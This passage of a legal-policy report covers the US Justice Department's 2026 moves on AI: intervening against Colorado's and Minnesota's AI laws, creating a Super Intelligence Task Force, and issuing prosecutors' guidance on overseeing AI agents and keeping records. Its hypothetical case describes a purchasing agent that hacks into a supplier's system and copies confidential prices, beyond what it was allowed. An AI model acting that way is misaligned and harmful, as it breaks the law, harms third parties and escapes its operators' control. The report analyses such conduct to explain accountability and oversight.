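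The states' best reply is that Congress has not passed a general law on AI. Trump's order supports this argument, since it calls for a bill that would preempt state laws. The work assigned to the FTC and the FCC could give the Department a basis for arguing preemption sooner than a bill would, but an FTC policy statement does not bind courts as a statute does, and the FCC would have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models.

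The commerce argument does not need a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even where Congress has done nothing. A challenger would argue that developers build one model for the whole country and cannot easily make a separate version for each state, so the strictest state would set the rules for everyone, including companies and customers in other states.

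Pork producers made a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, and the Supreme Court rejected it in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, although most of the farms were in other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has large practical effects elsewhere. The Court was mainly concerned with whether a law favours in-state businesses over outsiders, and most AI laws do not. A challenger can still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but courts seldom strike down an even-handed law on that ground.

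Companies have relied most on the First Amendment, arguing that it protects a model's output and the choices developers make in shaping it. If a court agrees, a state that bans certain outputs because of their content must usually show that its law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. States reply that they are regulating products and business conduct, and that courts are more lenient about laws requiring a company to disclose plain facts about what it sells. The federal government has no free-speech rights to assert against a state, so the Department can use this argument most easily by supporting a company that has already sued.

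Private challengers have had mixed results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, failed to win a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked a California law on disclosing training data while the case continued. xAI appealed, and the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported California in July. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Minnesota ruled against opponents of the state's election deepfake law who had sought a similar injunction, though their challenge continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) noted. These rulings leave the laws in force for now but do not establish that they are constitutional.

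### Colorado and disparate impact

The Department first joined one of xAI's cases in Colorado. The Colorado AI Act, which the state passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and its risks of discrimination. Companies using a system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, and tell people when it was involved in a decision about them.

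xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the Act was due to take effect on 30 June. It argued that the Act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April the Department moved to intervene, which would make it a party to the case. It argued only equal protection. One possible reason is that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 specifically allows the Attorney General to intervene in important equal protection cases about race, sex or religion.

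The Department's main argument was that Colorado was compelling companies to discriminate. The Act's definition of discrimination included disparate impact, which means that a practice falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it. If a bank's model rejected a larger share of Black applicants than white ones, for example, the bank and the developer might both fear liability. The Department argued that they would protect themselves by adjusting the model's outputs according to race.

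The Department also objected to an exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It argued that the exemption authorised deliberate discrimination. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said it was illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

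Colorado had good answers to both points. The Act required reasonable care rather than equal results. A company can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for example by dropping data that does little to predict whether a borrower will repay. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into federal employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. A court that accepted the Department's argument in full would put those federal laws in doubt as well. The exemption only took certain systems outside the Act, and companies using them still had to obey federal civil rights law.

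The Department had changed its position on disparate impact. In January 2023 it told a federal court in Massachusetts that renters could bring disparate-impact claims over tenant-screening software. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed, and in December 2025 the Department removed that liability from its civil rights regulations for organisations that receive federal money. It went further in the Colorado filing, arguing that a state violated the Constitution by imposing a kind of liability that the Department itself had supported three years earlier. The Department can still apply Monaco's principle that discrimination using AI is still discrimination, but under the new leadership the principle covers far fewer cases.

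The parties agreed to a pause, so no judge had to choose between these arguments at first. xAI would wait to request a preliminary injunction until Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had finished writing rules under the Act. Weiser would not enforce the Act against xAI, the only company the agreement protected, until the court had decided that request.

According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, although a federal proposal was still singling it out. The repeal was a political decision, so it set no precedent on equal protection. The lawsuit added pressure, but the repeal is weak evidence of the Department's influence because Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had both criticised the law, and legislators had already postponed it after failing to agree on changes.

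### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law had far more support within the state, and only one legislator voted against it. It bans websites, apps and software that let users turn a photograph of a real person into a realistic image showing intimate parts that the original does not show. The company offering the tool is liable, not the user, and faces penalties of up to $500,000. The governor signed the law on 7 May 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before it took effect.

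xAI did not dispute that the state had an interest in banning the distribution of such images without consent, Fortune (2026) reported. It objected that the law made a company liable even if it had tried to prevent the images, and that the law had no exceptions for consent, art or parody. Its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the state would punish xAI for letting a user "nudify themselves".

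The Department supported the company on 18 August with a statement of interest, which lets it give a court its views without becoming a party. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed it. Under Bondi's memo, his post also makes him vice chair of the AI Litigation Task Force. The Department shared Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery but argued that federal law already addressed it more carefully. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a complaint. Federal law also applies only to people who acted knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers images of adults only when they did not consent.

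For example, the Department wrote that Minnesota's law could cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. This reading is plausible because the state's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast, and does not specify a woman's breast. The Department's comparison with federal law is less persuasive, because states may usually go further than Congress and a difference between two laws does not by itself amount to preemption. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* noted that the Department did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law.

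Minnesota's lawyers answered that a company's terms of service are not enough, because "the repercussions only happen after the fact", when someone has already seen and reported an image. They said xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users who made such images. On free speech, Attorney General Keith Ellison argued that a few doubtful applications cannot invalidate a whole law. A court must find that a substantial number are unconstitutional relative to the law's legitimate uses, as quoted in MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). The swimming-pool example does little to meet that test unless such images are common among those the law forbids.

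Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI's delay in suing suggested it did not face irreparable harm, and that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He called the constitutional issues complex and promised to consider them fully.

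On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought the law probably violated free speech, or disagreed with Frank about the harm to xAI. The order does not show whether the Department's arguments influenced them.

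## The Super Intelligence Task Force and its guidance for companies

On 15 September 2026, eleven days after Judge Frank refused to block Minnesota's law, Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters at the White House that the Department would investigate "anybody associated with AI" who broke criminal law. He added that he did not think regulating AI was the Department's role, according to Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026). By early December he had set up a task force to coordinate that enforcement and told prosecutors how to judge the companies involved.

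### The Accord and the new name

Many state officials wanted more than this. On 24 September Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison, who was defending his state's law against xAI, joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general who asked Congress to immediately create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

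The administration took the opposite position five days later. On 29 September, Charles (2026) reported in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* that Blanche had rejected new AI laws, saying "We don't need it". That same day, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their most advanced systems and let outsiders review them, but the Accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and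 industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day. It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, as far as the law permits. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a machine that far exceeds human ability, but the Department uses the official term much more broadly. A footnote in its December guidance ties SI to the existing statutory definition of AI, along with the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities". The statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Robinson (2026) noted in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask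 whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that this covers many ordinary business tools. A company that uses software to screen invoices therefore cannot assume that guidance on "super intelligence" is meant only for companies like OpenAI.

### The two new bodies

On 5 November the Department announced the Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to a White House counterpart, the Super Intelligence Force, Dille reported. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House group.

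The task force targets foreign states and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI to commit fraud or other offences. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quoted Weiss as saying that the Department also had a responsibility to "ensure companies exercise vigorous internal controls" so that the technology behaves as intended. This is an unusual aim for prosecutors, who can punish a company whose weak controls contributed to a crime but have no general power to inspect the controls of a company they do not suspect of anything.

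The task force will also set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes, and will take over the AI Litigation Task Force, according to an internal memo by Blanche dated 13 October. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by the news site Nextgov for this, and adds that the Department had not disclosed the new unit's staff or budget, so it is hard to tell whether the task force adds prosecutors or only coordinates existing ones.

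Under Bondi's January memo, the old unit's only job was to sue over state AI laws. If the merger went ahead as reported, the officials who oppose state restrictions on AI companies now also help decide how the Department pursues crimes by AI companies. Woodward has already opposed one such restriction by signing the filing that supported xAI in Minnesota. In principle, a lawyer can think a state law unconstitutional and still prosecute the company that challenged it, but the combined role gives that company's critics a reason to ask whether the Department would do so.

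### The new Fraud Division

The task force coordinates cases, but other parts of the Department investigate and charge them. Corporate fraud cases now often go to the National Fraud Enforcement Division, which the Department created in 2026. A case like the one against the founder of Nate, who allegedly lied to investors about his company's AI, would suit that division.

Day, Feagles and Vrestona (2026) explained in *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesnt* that the division's prosecutors can extend an inquiry to related conduct without a referral to another part of the Department. Such referrals used to give a company's lawyers a chance to argue for a narrow investigation. Day and colleagues thought it remained unclear how the division would avoid clashing with other prosecutors over cases those prosecutors would ordinarily handle.

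The Fraud Division received a memo in October 2026 on how to handle corporate cases. Its prosecutors should follow the Department's general policies on corporate enforcement, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. The article quoted the law firm Mayer Brown, which called the memo the Department's "most detailed explanation to date" of the division's approach. One of the general policies, adopted on 10 March 2026, is the Department's first department-wide policy for companies that report their own crimes. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases “First-Ever” Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explained that the May 2025 version was narrower.

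The division will also create a whistleblower programme, and its Corporate Enforcement Section will check that companies keep the promises they make when they settle criminal cases (Appel, 2026, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*). Whistleblowers could be especially useful in AI cases, because the hardest thing to prove is often what managers knew about a system's behaviour, and the best witness may be an engineer who warned them.

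### What prosecutors will ask

Blanche sent the nine-page guidance of 3 December to the heads of all the Department's components and to every US attorney. According to the Department's announcement, it covers companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, so it applies to both a bank that licenses a chatbot and the company that built it. Woodward said the guidance should encourage companies to adopt AI safely and make the Department's decisions more predictable.

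The guidance supplements the Department of Justice's 2024 compliance questions and the Justice Manual's section on compliance programs. Prosecutors still start with the same three basic questions about a program's design, resources and results, and may still ask how a company's AI compares with human decision-making. But the 2024 questions came from the Criminal Division alone, and Blanche has now given prosecutors across the Department questions about AI to consider.

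The biggest change in substance concerns AI agents, software that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as negotiating with a supplier and placing the order. In 2024 prosecutors asked whether staff used AI only for its intended purpose. They will now also examine what the company permitted the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks of the work. An agent that can move money needs closer supervision than one that drafts emails. Blanche wrote that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a compliance program is effective. A company therefore needs some evidence that its agent obeys the instructions.

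The 2024 questions on monitoring already covered how a company holds people accountable for its use of AI. Smalley reported that under the new guidance, a company should also be ready to explain which tools it uses to track and reduce risks, and how managers learn of and respond to incidents. Prosecutors will also consider how well a company's leaders understand the risks, so the chief executive cannot safely leave the subject to the technical staff.

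The 2024 questions also covered controls to check that AI is trustworthy and reliable, which in practice requires some testing. Blanche did not prescribe any test, but Weiss said the public would be safer if companies limited agents' authority, monitored their effects in real time and welcomed "independent testing". Weiss co-chairs the task force, so a company's lawyers would be unwise to ignore that preference.

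The questions about records go well beyond the 2024 questions on AI. Prosecutors should evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the system did. Robinson lists some of the sample questions, including whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

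Blanche singled out "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider of an AI model does not store customers' prompts or the model's answers. Companies often want this to protect trade secrets or personal data. Prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A law firm that uses a model to summarise confidential files has a good reason to choose zero retention. A trading company whose AI agent makes deals overnight would have more trouble defending it, unless its own systems logged the deals. Robinson noted that it is still unclear how companies that delete data to comply with privacy laws will be treated.

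The guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology, test, record-keeping method or compliance structure. Companies will probably still keep more records, because general counsels who read that prosecutors may question zero data retention will want to have an answer. The 2024 questions influenced companies in the same way.

*AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) had concluded in March that the Department saw AI as a source of new compliance problems. Blanche put more weight on continuity, writing that AI falls under "long-standing, pre-existing legal obligations". The two views are compatible, because a company needs new controls to avoid committing old offences with software that acts by itself.

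As under the 2024 questions, a company can earn credit for a sensible program that did not prevent the misconduct. Finding a problem early enough to fix and report it "can strongly support" the conclusion that the program worked. Blanche also called the White House Accord informative but did not make it a standard. It is unclear how prosecutors will use the Accord, especially against a small company that never signed it and only rents its AI from a signatory.

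### Wilful blindness and unplanned behaviour

Blanche wrote that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Most serious federal offences require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, which courts do not attribute to software. Courts generally hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee committed in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. If nobody at the company intended, knew about or deliberately ignored what an AI system did, there is usually no employee's crime to attribute to the company.

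A company cannot escape liability by giving a criminal task to AI. An executive who tells an AI agent to send false invoices is as guilty as one who tells an accountant to do it. Managers also cannot protect themselves by refusing to find out what their software is doing, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge for many offences.

The Supreme Court set out two requirements for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it drew on criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The usual example is a courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to open it. Carelessness, such as a manager forgetting to read a safety report, is only negligence. But a manager who orders staff to stop writing such reports because of what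 they would probably reveal may be wilfully blind.

Bad controls are not usually a crime, for the same reason. Prosecutors may find a program deficient without proving any state of mind. Blanche's guidance notes limited exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, under which banks must maintain a program against money laundering. A bank that wilfully fails to do so commits an offence even if prosecutors cannot prove that anyone laundered money through it.

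The guidance also notes that the Department can bring civil cases, and cites the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Under that Act, the Department does not have to prove that a company meant to cheat, since reckless disregard for the truth is enough. If a hospital's AI system overcharged the government's health programmes for months while managers ignored obvious errors, the hospital could owe three times the government's losses even if no one had committed a crime.

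### A hypothetical case

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to find the lowest prices among its suppliers, and the agent enters a supplier's computer system without permission and copies a confidential price list. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation.

If nobody at the wholesaler told the agent to intrude or had reason to expect it, prosecutors would find it very hard to identify a crime. Such an intrusion is the kind of unplanned behaviour that Blanche described. The supplier might still sue, and prosecutors would want to see the agent's instructions before accepting that the intrusion was an accident.

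Suppose the agent had done the same thing to another supplier a month earlier. An engineer warned the purchasing manager, who told the engineer to stop checking the agent's activity and left it running because the prices were useful. The manager had good reason to believe that the agent would break in again and deliberately avoided confirming it, so both requirements for wilful blindness seem to be met. A defence lawyer could still argue that wilful blindness can only replace knowledge, whereas the anti-hacking law requires intent. Prosecutors would answer that someone who keeps using a tool while knowing what it will do intends the result. Their case would be stronger if the manager had written that the agent should carry on. The wholesaler would also struggle to earn credit for its compliance program, because a manager suppressed the warning it produced.

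In a third version, the wholesaler's monitoring detects the first intrusion within hours. Staff shut the agent down, preserve the evidence, delete the price list, and tell the supplier and the Department. Prosecutors could treat the quick discovery as a sign that the controls worked. If they later learned that an employee had secretly told the agent to get the prices by any means, the company's early report would help it qualify for leniency under the March 2026 policy. Reporting is risky, however, because it gives the supplier grounds for a lawsuit and prosecutors a case they might never have found.

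In all three versions, an innocent company can use a full log to show prosecutors what it told the agent to do, instead of having to ask them to believe its employees.

It is unclear how the Department has applied these principles to a real incident. Neither its announcement of the task force nor its December press release mentions the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

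### Is existing law enough?

When Blanche issued the guidance, the administration was facing a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers over its reluctance to regulate AI, Smalley reported. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September wanted rules for how companies develop AI. Prosecutors cannot set such rules, because they normally act after someone has broken the law. They cannot order a company to test a model before releasing it, and they may have nobody to charge when a model causes serious harm that nobody intended.

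The Department's case for relying on existing law, which Monaco also made in 2024, is strongest when people use AI to commit familiar crimes. This approach also spares companies from rules that could soon become outdated, and the task force can revise its guidance faster than Congress can amend a statute. But these arguments do not resolve the attorneys general's concerns about accidents. Blanche's own account of unplanned behaviour confirms that criminal law often does not apply to accidents. Civil suits can fill part of this gap, but mostly after the damage has occurred.

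Other critics doubt that the Department will apply its standards evenly. Andrew Weissmann, a former federal prosecutor, wrote on 4 December that the Department was "plainly NOT applying" the new guidance to Nvidia and had left out an exception for "a friend of the President". He said that Nvidia had never had a chief compliance officer and was only now looking for one, and that there was no known investigation of the company.

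Weissmann's conclusion was premature, because the guidance was one day old and does not require any particular compliance structure, and the Megaspeed investigation was still under way. But the lack of a chief compliance officer would be relevant to whether Nvidia's program had enough authority and resources, and Blanche and Trump had both already defended the company or its chief executive. Prosecutors rarely explain publicly why they did not charge a company, so outsiders may never learn how much Nvidia's controls counted in any decision not to charge it.
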